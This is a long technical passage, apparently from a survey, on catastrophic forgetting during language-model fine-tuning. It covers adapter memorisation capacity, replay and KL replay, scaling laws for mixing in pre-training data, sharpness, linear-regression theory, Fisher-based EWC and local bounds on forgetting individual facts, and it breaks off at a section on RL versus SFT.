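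In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) directly measured the bits that fine-tuning stores by repeating the random-string test on adapters, the matrices that LoRA adds to a model. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, and the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on where they were placed. With about the same number of parameters, adapters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at least 10 megabytes.

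Ordinary training uses very little of the available capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with room for over 4 million bits on 2,000 three-digit additions. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to those examples, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO stored about 57 at the same accuracy. These figures leave out whatever the adapter learned about addition in general, so they understate the total. When the researchers planted two-digit secret codes in the training data, SFT kept 92% of the information in them. GRPO kept none, because the model hardly ever produced the codes in its own answers.

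### A small model that really was full

None of this rules out a capacity limit in a small model that has trained for a very long time. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) produced such a limit in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They first trained small models on mixtures of English and Spanish, varying the share of Spanish, until the models stopped improving. No model reached a low loss on both languages, and models trained with a larger share of Spanish were worse at English. Forgetting could not explain this, because both languages were in the data from the start.

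They then fine-tuned two models with 6 million parameters on Spanish. One had been pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The other had been pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion in all. During fine-tuning, replaying text like the pre-training data discouraged both models from changing what they already did. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. In the heavily trained model, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse, and changing the strength of the replay only changed the balance between the two.

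Replay works here by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed data

The weight λ sets how much the old data counts. Marek and colleagues compared two replay terms. Next-token replay trains on the old text in the usual way. KL replay keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and penalises KL(starting model‖current model) at every token of the old text, so the current model is trained to match the starting model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just to predict the one that came next.

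A language model can generate the old text itself, so the original dataset isn't needed. When the text comes from the starting model, both kinds of replay push the parameters in the same direction on average, but next-token replay is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer. In a toy test, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, then reversing digits, then sorting them, then addition modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. It forgot none of the earlier tasks when it also trained on examples of them sampled from a frozen copy of itself.

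A larger test used a 205-million-parameter model, pre-trained on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. KL replay led to the least forgetting, and it worked as well with self-generated text as with the real pre-training data. Next-token replay was almost as effective. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. But LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the adapter had not overwritten the old knowledge, and removing it would have restored everything the model had lost.

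These results suggest that replay can help distinguish forgetting caused by limited capacity from forgetting caused by the training loss. The ordinary fine-tuning loss doesn't include old tasks, so a model can get worse at them without penalty. Replay adds that penalty by including old data in training. If forgetting then disappears, the model had enough capacity for both the old and new tasks. If it persists however heavily the old data is weighted, the likely cause is too little capacity.

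By this test, the 205-million-parameter model had spare capacity and the heavily trained 6-million-parameter model did not. In further English–Spanish runs, Marek and colleagues set a target for Spanish and varied the strength of replay. With weak replay, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With strong replay, the small or heavily trained models could not reach it within 100 passes through the data. Among models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss, the larger ones forgot less. Larger models also forgot less in a separate sweep with mathematics, but replay made a much bigger difference than size.

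The lightly trained model's "spare capacity" was room to find better patterns, not simply empty storage. At 20 tokens per parameter, it had read about 120 million tokens. Small models like it end up with a loss of roughly 3.2 nats (4.6 bits) per token, so that text carries about 550 million bits, some 25 times what 6 million parameters can store. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until they are full, then start replacing those passages with general patterns. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred capacity from model size and pre-training loss and did not measure the information stored. A model that misses its target within 100 passes might also be hard to train rather than full. Their mixture experiment avoids most of this doubt, since those models saw both languages throughout and trained to convergence.

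### Replay on a real starting model

In their most practical experiment, Marek and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Meta has not released the model's pre-training data, so they generated a substitute by giving the model only the marker that opens a document and letting it continue. The resulting text resembled pre-training data and included the start of a clinical trial report, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code.

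Standard fine-tuning made the model better at Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. KL replay removed almost all of that loss, whether it used the model's own text or public pre-training data from a different model, OLMo 3. Next-token replay on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forced the model to learn another unfamiliar dataset. Thede and colleagues similarly found that public instruction data can overwrite a maker's tuning as easily as legal data can. KL replay avoids this problem because it uses the text only to check that the model's predictions have not changed.

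So this model had enough capacity to learn Verilog, and most of what it lost in ordinary fine-tuning was avoidable. It is less clear whether the method protects safety behaviour, because the three tests did not cover refusals and text that resembles web pages contains few requests the model could refuse. A developer who wanted to keep refusals would probably have to replay conversations as well.

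### Does 1% of old data prevent forgetting?

A developer who does have the old data needs to know how much of it to mix in. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted a formula to find out. They pre-trained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on 100 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned each on 12 domains, with five dataset sizes from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and with old data making up 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5% of the mixture. That makes 1,500 runs. For each run they took the point where the loss on held-out domain text was lowest, and measured the loss on pre-training text there. The results fit

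L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

where L₀ is the loss on pre-training text before fine-tuning and L is the loss after it. D is the number of domain tokens available, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of old data as a fraction, so 1% is 0.01. The other five numbers are constants fitted separately for each domain.

For scientific papers from arXiv, A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. For the smallest model and the largest dataset, 30 million tokens, D^β is about 175 and N^α is about 430,000. Without old data, the middle term is therefore 1,523 × 175 / 430,000 ≈ 0.62 nats. With 1% old data, 1 + Bp is 6.44 and (1 + Bp)^α is 3.97, so the middle term falls to 0.16 nats. The same calculation for the largest model gives the remaining values in the table.

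| Predicted rise in loss on pre-training text, in nats | No old data | 1% old data |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68 | 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 | 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.07 |

Using 1% of old data reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it, although Bethune and colleagues conclude that it "prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set". By their own formula, it removes about three quarters of the middle term and none of E, so the total rise falls by 68% for the small model and by 34% for the large one. The small model's remaining rise of 0.22 nats means that the typical token of old text loses about a fifth of its probability, instead of half.

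How close 1% comes to preventing forgetting depends on the domain. With each domain's constants, it removes 96% of the middle term for a set of mathematics problems, 76% for medical abstracts, 63% for legal text and only 51% for Wikipedia. Mathematics differs most from ordinary web text and causes heavy forgetting, so it leaves the most room for improvement.

In the large model, E accounts for more than half the predicted rise even when no old data is mixed in. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pre-training ended on, which undoes some of the benefit of having lowered the rate. They expect the same loss even if all the fine-tuning data were old, so this part of forgetting has nothing to do with the domain or with capacity.

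Mixing in old data has only small drawbacks by comparison. One run reached its best point after seeing only about 600,000 tokens of it. The loss on the domain barely changed with p, so a developer who leaves old data out accepts more forgetting for almost no gain. When domain data was scarce, a little old data even lowered the domain loss by reducing overfitting.

A developer can also use the formula to predict that a large model will forget little of its pre-training text, but not precisely how much. When fitted only on models up to 334 million parameters and datasets up to 3 million tokens, the formula predicted the loss of the two largest models on larger datasets with an average error of 0.83%. This error is a percentage of the whole loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning. On a loss of 3 nats, it would be 0.025 nats, about half of the middle term for the largest model.

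Bethune and colleagues interpret the formula in terms of capacity. They argue that old data reserves some parameters for the old task, so making it 1% of the arXiv mixture has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 6.4 times larger. But they explain the D^β term differently, saying that a larger dataset allows more training steps before overfitting and so moves the model further from its starting point. A good fit therefore doesn't show which mechanism causes forgetting. The formula also doesn't cover instruction-tuned behaviour. It implies that models with billions of parameters should forget very little, whereas Thede and colleagues found sizeable losses in models with up to 80 billion parameters and little relation to size. Those losses included shorter answers and weaker instruction-following, which can occur even when a model still predicts web text well.

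### Full or fragile?

Heavy pre-training has another effect that could explain why such models forget more. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, saved at different points in its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, versions with more pre-training always did better. After instruction tuning on a public dataset of conversations, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on school science questions. It did no better than a version with half as much pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model had only about 430 tokens per parameter, against 3,000 for the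 smaller one.

Capacity is one possible explanation, since a model that has fitted the old text more closely has more to lose. Springer and colleagues favour the explanation that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Random noise adds no new knowledge, so the damage cannot come from making room for it.

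They also proved that this can happen in a very simple network, which multiplies its input by two d × d matrices and learns the features of a task one at a time, strongest first. Suppose a feature has strength σ. Learning it removes an error of σ². But once the network uses the feature, random noise of variance γ² in the weights disturbs it and adds an expected error of 2dγ²σ. The net change in the loss is therefore at least

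(2dγ² − σ) × σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 still lowers the loss after noise by 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Past a certain point, everything more the network learns raises the loss after noise. The network has enough parameters to represent the whole task exactly, so this result doesn't depend on limited capacity.

The best evidence for sensitivity in language models comes from changing it while holding size fixed. In Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, the argument starts from an approximation. For small changes, the rise in the old loss is about

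½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

where curvature is how steeply the old loss bends upwards in the direction of the change. Sharpness-aware minimisation tries to keep it low during pre-training. At each step it nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest, works out the update from there, and applies that update to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes do little harm.

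Watts and colleagues pre-trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with and without this method, then fine-tuned them on code. At the same final loss on code, loss on pre-training text had risen by 0.5 in the standard model and by 0.1 in the model trained with the method. The advantage remained when they compared models of the same size and pre-training loss, which should have forgotten equally if capacity alone explained forgetting. Applying the method to the last 50 billion tokens of training for an existing 1-billion-parameter model also cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

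The learning rate used in fine-tuning also affects forgetting. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested four models with a billion parameters each and found that a higher learning rate caused more forgetting even when the model ended with the same fine-tuning loss. By contrast, Marek and colleagues found that among their 6-million-parameter models with equal pre-training loss, those pre-trained at a higher learning rate forgot less, with or without replay.

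The two accounts partly overlap, because a model that stores more information in each parameter has to set that parameter more precisely. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of fully trained models to 8 bits, the models lost none of their stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Some of the fragility of heavily trained models may therefore arise because they are nearly full. But Watts and colleagues' results show that much of it can be avoided without making the model larger. A direct test would be to pre-train a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter with sharpness-aware updates, then repeat the Spanish experiment with replay. If the model still lost as much English for each gain in Spanish, the limit would be capacity.

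For now, capacity seems to be a real limit for very small models with very long pre-training, but it does not seem to explain most forgetting in ordinary domain fine-tuning. Developers do use models near that limit. Marek and colleagues note that developers who want small models that are cheap to run now train them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

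### Dividing the training budget

An organisation that does its own pre-training can also choose when to stop general training and start specialising. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* examines how to divide a fixed training budget between the two stages. The plan is to train one general model, copy it 16 times, and continue training each copy on one domain. With D tokens of general training and D′ for each copy, the total is D + 16D′ tokens. Domain training helps a copy more than general training does, but general training helps all 16 copies.

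The study fits a formula for the loss on a domain:

loss = E₀ + E_Δ + A / (D′^α₁ + c × D^α₂) + B / N^κ

The third term shrinks with both kinds of training, and c and the two exponents determine how much a general token helps in the domain. Capacity enters through E_Δ, an extra loss that a small model cannot remove by general training alone, because it has to spread its parameters over all the domains. This extra loss shrinks if the model is larger or specialises. Fitted on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the formula predicted the loss of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012.

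For a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a budget of 720 billion tokens, the formula gives 340 billion tokens as the best amount of general training, which leaves about 24 billion for each copy. Across five specialist subjects, the resulting models had 9% lower perplexity than a single model that used the whole budget for general training. With a small budget, it is better to train a single model. As the budget grows, the best amount of general training rises but makes up a smaller share of it.

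To illustrate why splitting helps, the researchers trained a model with 12.9 million parameters on two invented phone books of 80,000 entries each. If the books shared no entries, recall was best when 20 to 40% of the training budget went to both books together before the split. With much more joint training, recall fell towards zero. The researchers' explanation is that two books hold too much for one model, but 160,000 names and 22-digit numbers come to about 13 million bits, roughly half of what the model should hold at 2 bits per parameter. The model may have needed more training rather than more parameters, which would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 1,000 exposures.

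With this kind of split, each copy can still forget the other 15 domains, but this doesn't matter because a router sends each question to the copy trained on the nearest domain. The approach requires storing and serving all 16 copies, and accuracy on general questions fell by half a point to three points when only a few were available. For a developer with one domain, the study's advice is to keep training on it until the data runs out, because general capability is not part of what the formula minimises. Bethune and colleagues' forgetting law does include general capability, but they fitted it only to models pre-trained on 100 tokens per parameter, far fewer than in the models most developers start from.

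## What has been proved about learning one task after another?

Models often forget an old task when they learn a new one, even if they have enough capacity to perform both. Linear regression is simple enough that we can work out by hand how this happens, and some of the results proved for it also apply to neural networks.

### Two tasks and two weights

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study what happens when such a model learns a series of tasks without going back to earlier data. They assume that one set of weights solves every task perfectly, so no task contradicts another. They also assume that the model has more weights than any single task can determine, and that training on each task continues until the error on that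 task is zero. Gradient descent then makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the new task.

The simplest case has two weights and one training example per task. The old task's input x₁ and the new task's input x₂ are vectors of length 1 with an angle φ between them. Let w* be the weights that solve both tasks. The starting weights w already fit the old task and are a distance c from w*.

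Both w and w* give the right answer on x₁, so the difference between them must be at right angles to x₁. We can therefore write x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (cos φ, sin φ) and w − w* = (0, c). The starting model's error on the new task is

x₂ · (w − w*) = c sin φ

Gradient descent removes this error by moving the weights along x₂, so the update is Δ = −c sin φ × x₂. The same update changes the prediction on the old input by

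x₁ · Δ = −c sin φ cos φ = −½ c sin 2φ

The old prediction was exactly right before the update, so the squared error on the old task is now

forgetting = c² sin²(2φ) / 4

| Angle between the tasks | Length of the update, divided by c | Share of the update that affects the old task | Forgetting, divided by c² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
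| 80° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Learning a new task harms performance on the old one most when the two tasks are moderately similar. At 0 degrees, a model that fits the old task already fits the new one, so there is nothing to learn. At 90 degrees, the model has a lot to learn, but the update doesn't affect its predictions on the old task. At 45 degrees, the update is large and much of it affects the old task.

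The model in this example has enough capacity, since w* solves both tasks. Training on the new task also moves its weights closer to w*, from a distance of c to c cos φ. Its performance on the old task still gets worse, because many different weights fit the new task equally well and gradient descent stops at the ones nearest to where it started.

For tasks with many examples, a set of "principal angles" between the two groups of inputs replaces the single angle. Evron and colleagues proved that the model is certain to forget nothing, whatever the correct answers are, only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. They point out that earlier experiments on neural networks also found little forgetting when tasks were very similar or very different.

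This result depends on how we define similarity. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) derives bounds on forgetting that never fall as the tasks become less similar. Its experiments measured dissimilarity by the number of categories that a later classification task did not share with the first, and forgetting rose steadily with that number. The linear result also doesn't cover tasks that contradict each other, which no single set of weights can satisfy even when the angle between their inputs is 0 degrees.

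### Longer sequences and repeated tasks

Evron and colleagues constructed longer sequences in which a model that sees each task once forgets almost everything, with nearly the largest possible average error on the earlier tasks. Neighbouring tasks in these sequences are similar, so each update brings the weights only slightly closer to a solution that fits all the tasks. The last task, however, differs sharply from most of the earlier ones.

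Repeating tasks reduces forgetting. Suppose a model starts with all its weights at zero, the weights that solve both tasks have length 1 as a vector, and training alternates between the two tasks. The worst possible average loss over the two tasks is 0.125 after one round and about 0.009 after ten. The angle between the tasks that produces this worst case also shrinks, from 45 degrees to about 13, because repetition reduces the loss quickly when the angle is large and slowly when it is small. This gives some theoretical support for replay, which mixes data from earlier tasks into later training.

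Learning tasks in a random order also limits forgetting, even without repeats. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved that if a model learns T compatible tasks once each in random order, its expected forgetting shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^¼, however many weights it has. The earlier bound for random orders grew with the number of weights, which made it useless for very large models. But the new bound falls slowly. Ignoring constants, it takes 10,000 tasks to reach 0.1, while domain fine-tuning usually has two or three stages in a fixed order. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) shows that choosing the order greedily, based on how similar the tasks are, can make forgetting worse when the model sees each task only once.

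### From inputs to gradients

A language model's output is not linear in its parameters, but a small enough parameter change Δθ changes an output f(x) by approximately ∇f(x) · Δθ, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani et al., 2020) assumes that these gradients stay the same throughout training. This is approximately true of extremely wide networks under certain conditions, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The network then behaves like a linear model whose inputs are these gradients. Two prompts count as similar if the same parameter changes would alter the answers to both, even if they look nothing alike.

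Doan and colleagues measure forgetting as the total squared change in predictions on old inputs, and derive an exact formula for it. For a single new task, they also give a simpler upper bound:

forgetting ≤ σ² × cos²θ × r²

Here σ measures how strongly the old predictions respond to parameter changes, θ is the smallest principal angle between the old and new gradients, and r measures how much of the new task the model still has to learn. They conclude that forgetting increases as tasks become more aligned. This seems to contradict the regression result. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound.

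In the two-weight example, however, the bound is exact. There σ is 1 and r is c sin φ, so the formula again gives c² sin²φ cos²φ. The two conclusions differ because one holds the remaining error r fixed and the other holds the distance c fixed. More overlap always does more harm when r is fixed, but when c is fixed, it also leaves the model less to learn.

So new data is most dangerous when the model gets it badly wrong and it depends on the same parameters as the model's existing abilities. This fits the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, in which new facts about place-like names damaged existing knowledge but facts about random identifiers did not. The analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to remove from each update the part that lies along the gradients of stored old examples. This remedy is reliable only if the gradients barely change during fine-tuning.

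### How much does a learner have to remember?

These results are about gradient descent, which carries forward only the current weights. A different method might avoid forgetting by storing something about the old tasks. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, asked how much any method would have to store. Their learner can draw any number of examples from the current task, but can carry only a fixed number of bits of memory to the next one. At the end, it must classify examples from every task with an error rate of at most ε. As in the regression results, a single rule is correct for all the tasks.

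Writing that rule down takes roughly d × b bits. Here b is the number of bits in one example and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible rules are. But Chen and colleagues proved that for some sets of rules, a learner that sees k + 1 tasks once each needs at least a constant times

k × d × b / ε bits.

With 11 tasks and a permitted error of 1%, that is 1,000 × d × b, up to the constant.

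The learner needs so much memory because the last task determines which old examples matter, and by then the old data is gone. In a simplified version of the proof, the possible examples are divided into k blocks. Each early task contains a few items from one block, all with the answer "yes". The last task contains many other items from one of these blocks, with the answer "no". The correct rule is to answer "yes" to everything outside that block, and inside it only to the few items from the earlier task. The learner could have ignored the early items from all the other blocks, but it had no way to identify those blocks before the last task. It must either have memorised the early items from every block or memorise a very large number of "no" items at the end.

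Going back over the tasks greatly reduces the memory needed. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes about 4 ln(k/ε) passes through the whole sequence (28 in the example above) and needs only slightly more than d × b bits. The algorithm must be able to combine several rules into an answer that is not itself one of the allowed rules. They also prove that a learner that can only answer with one of the allowed rules needs far more passes to save as much memory.

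These bounds apply to every possible training method, but they can't be used to calculate how many parameters a medical model needs, because they describe the worst case for specially constructed rules and leave the constants unspecified. The memory in these bounds includes everything the learner carries from one task to the next. A model that writes its own replay text, as in the experiments of Marek and colleagues, is still subject to the bounds, because the text comes from information already stored in its parameters.

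### Why equal updates do unequal damage

For small updates, a simple rule predicts which parameter changes will do the most harm. It comes from expanding the KL divergence from the starting model to the tuned model in powers of the parameter change Δθ. The constant term is zero, because without a change the two models are identical. The linear term is also zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and a rise in some of them has to be offset by a fall in others. The first term that remains is quadratic:

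KL(starting model‖tuned model) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of g gᵀ over answers sampled from the starting model, where g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) and *FAdam* (2024) both give this derivation.

If the starting model generated the old text, the expected rise in loss on that text is exactly this KL divergence. For other text, the rule gives the rise in loss only if the starting model's probabilities match the data. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that F then equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

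Large models don't always meet this condition. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) examined a 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI on Wikipedia text and found that its Hessian had large negative eigenvalues. F never has negative eigenvalues, so it can't equal the Hessian there, and some parameter changes would lower the loss on that text. The researchers call the result only indicative, partly because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on.

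The eigenvalues of F show how sensitive the outputs are to movement in different directions. Suppose F has an eigenvalue of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and consider two updates of length 0.1:

- In the sensitive direction, the loss rises by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats.
- In the insensitive direction, it rises by ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 nats.

The first update does 10,000 times as much damage as the second, although both move the parameters equally far. A developer who could accept a rise of 0.05 nats could move the parameters only 0.03 in the sensitive direction, but 3.2 in the other if the approximation still held at that distance. How far the parameters move is therefore a poor guide to how much the model forgets. This also applies to safety behaviour if the old prompts include requests the model should refuse.

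In the two-weight regression, the rule is exact with the Hessian of the squared error in place of F. All the curvature is along x₁, the old input, so only the part of the update in that direction causes forgetting.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds this rule to the training loss as a penalty. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed minimising

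loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, Fᵢ is its entry on the diagonal of F, and λ determines how much the old task counts. They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back towards its old value and is stiffer for the parameters that mattered more.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. After the old task, some parameter values are more probable than others, and this distribution serves as the starting belief for the new task. The exact distribution is too complicated to calculate, so the method approximates it with a bell curve centred on the old parameters. The Fisher values determine how narrow the curve is for each parameter.

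Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits and then the same digits with their pixels shuffled in several fixed ways. Ordinary training made the network forget the earlier versions. A penalty that resisted changes to every parameter equally preserved more of the old skill, but kept the network from learning the new task properly. EWC allowed it to do both. In another experiment, an agent learned ten Atari games in turn, scoring 1 for each game it played at human level. Ordinary training left its total below 1 because it never learned to play more than one game at a time, while EWC enabled it to learn several.

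EWC simplifies the quadratic rule by using only the diagonal of F. A full Fisher matrix for a model with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. But the diagonal ignores how parameters interact. Suppose two parameters have the Fisher matrix

F = [ 50  −50 ; −50  50 ]

Raising both parameters by 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged because their effects cancel. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 increases the loss by 1 nat. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is 0.5 nats for both updates, so it discourages a harmless change and underestimates a harmful one. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a less computationally demanding way to keep some of this information about directions. The method protects the dominant directions of the model's weight matrices, which overlap strongly with the directions that are sensitive according to F.

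How researchers estimate the diagonal also affects the results. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, by van de Ven (2025), compared five methods on a network that learned to classify photographs two categories at a time. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with a common approximation that uses only the correct answer for each example, and 84.9% with the exact calculation. The exact calculation on just 500 old examples per task gave 84.6%. The exact method needs a separate gradient for every possible answer, which is easy with two categories but impractical with a language model's whole vocabulary.

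EWC also needs old data, or a substitute for it, to estimate which parameters mattered for earlier tasks. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) used exam questions from MMLU for this. This estimate protects the parameters that affect answers to exam questions, but it may not protect those that matter only for refusals or a polite tone.

### Testing the local theory on language models

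EWC, the Fisher rule and the kernel analysis all use measurements near the starting model to describe what happens during fine-tuning. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how far such measurements can be trusted. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using LoRA and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and tracked 64 facts that each model should keep. For each fact, they recorded the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely of three wrong answers. A fact counts as forgotten if its margin falls below zero at any checkpoint, usually within 40 training steps.

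They made one reference run, then nudged the parameters in eight important directions at various points, repeated the rest of the run with the same data, and measured how much each margin changed. From these measurements they built a linear model that predicts the effect of any small nudge in those directions. At a low learning rate, its predictions for new nudges had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured changes.

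The model still couldn't forecast forgetting reliably. Su and Zhang preregistered five predictions based on it, and all five missed their targets on new data. For example, they predicted that changing the direction of random noise added to training would change the share of facts forgotten by 14.5 percentage points, but the measured difference was 3.2 points. A statistic used to rank facts by prediction error had a correlation of 0.639 on earlier data but only 0.075 on a fresh set. The closest prediction, of each fact's chance of being forgotten, was off by an average of 6 percentage points, against a limit of 5.

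The main problem was that training moved the parameters well beyond the range in which Su and Zhang had checked the linear predictions. In the smallest model, that range was parameter changes of up to 0.08, but forgetting a typical fact took a change of about 1.4, or 18 times as large. Random variation between training runs was enough to move the parameters by about 0.77 in 40 steps, so every run left the tested range whether or not the model forgot anything. Watts and colleagues similarly warn that fine-tuning can move a model far enough for the terms omitted from the quadratic rule to dominate.

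### What local measurements can't settle

More precise probes would not solve this problem. Su and Zhang proved that for any tested region, two training processes can match inside it in every value, in any chosen number of derivatives, and in their random noise, but differ outside it. The probability of a later event, such as forgetting a fact, can then be 0 in one process and 1 in the other.

The proof starts with a smooth function that is zero throughout the tested region and rises only outside it. Adding this function to the forces that drive training changes nothing inside the region, so no measurement there can detect it. Once training leaves the region, the function can push the model towards forgetting or away from it. If the probability of an event differs by p between two training processes that are identical inside the region, any forecast of that probability based only on data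 from the region must be wrong by at least p/2 for one of them.

A forecast beyond the tested region therefore needs an extra assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the model's responses can change. The result doesn't show that real language models behave so erratically. Su and Zhang also proved that if someone runs a local model forward, its error in the probability of any event is at most the accumulated local error plus the probability of leaving the tested region. In their experiments, training almost always left the region, so the bound was no help.

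### Limits for individual facts

Su and Zhang therefore stopped trying to forecast the whole run and looked for an upper limit on the chance that a margin ever gets close to zero. For a linear approximation of the margin, they proved that

probability ≤ exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + s(a − R)/3)) )

where a is how far above a boundary near zero the margin stays in the reference run. V is an allowance for random variation between runs, and s is the most that one training step can move the margin. R limits the extra movement that can occur because the margin's response to a nudge changes during training. The formula applies only if R is smaller than a.

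Suppose a = 1, V = 0.03, s = 0.03 and R = 0.4. The bound is then exp(−5), or about 0.7%. Leaving R out would reduce it to about 4 in a million. If R were 1.2, the formula would give no guarantee.

Su and Zhang tested the bound in 112 conditions that differed in model, data, learning rate or random seed, usually with 32 new training runs in each. They excluded facts the model had already forgotten in the reference run, and certified a fact if the bound on its chance of being forgotten was below 5%.

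| Version of the bound | Facts certified | Conditions where it failed | Certified facts forgotten, counting every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| With R | 23.8% | 0 | 0 of 34,256 |
| Without R | 81.0% | 14 | 344 of 118,928 |

The version without R failed on 34 facts, and R was at least as large as a for all of them. On those facts, the margins typically varied between runs by about 15 times as much as the linear model predicted. None of the 1,436 facts with R below a was forgotten in any run. Most of the facts with a large R survived too, so R above a indicated only a risk of forgetting. The version with R is therefore safe but very cautious, and leaves out three quarters of the facts.

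Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results, so they tested it on 43 new conditions. The full bound held in all of them. The version without R failed on three facts, all with R at least as large as a, which weakly confirms where the failures occur. An alternative rule that judged each condition as a whole had worked on all the earlier data but failed on new starting states.

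The proof covers only the linear approximation of the language model, so the evidence that the bound works on real models is experimental. That evidence comes from SGD runs of 40 or 80 steps. Developers usually fine-tune with a different optimiser, Adam, under which the responses to nudges stopped being linear after about ten steps.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The probes typically take as much computation as 38 ordinary runs for a 40-step run, and as much as 68 ordinary runs for an 80-step run. A developer could get a similar guarantee by repeating the fine-tuning 59 times and checking that the model retains the fact every time. Su and Zhang suggest the method is worthwhile when an organisation will run the same update many times from one starting model, for example to adapt it for many users.

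## Does the change in a model's outputs predict what it forgets?

The distance a model's parameters move is a poor guide to what it forgets, so researchers have tried measuring how far its answers move instead. Ideally they would compare answers on everything the model could already do, but nobody can list all of that for a general-purpose model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore used the new task. They propose an "empirical forgetting law", according to which a model forgets more the larger

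KL(starting model‖tuned model)

is on prompts from the new task. If the law holds, a developer could estimate how much a medical model has forgotten about programming from medical prompts alone.

### RL and SFT at equal skill

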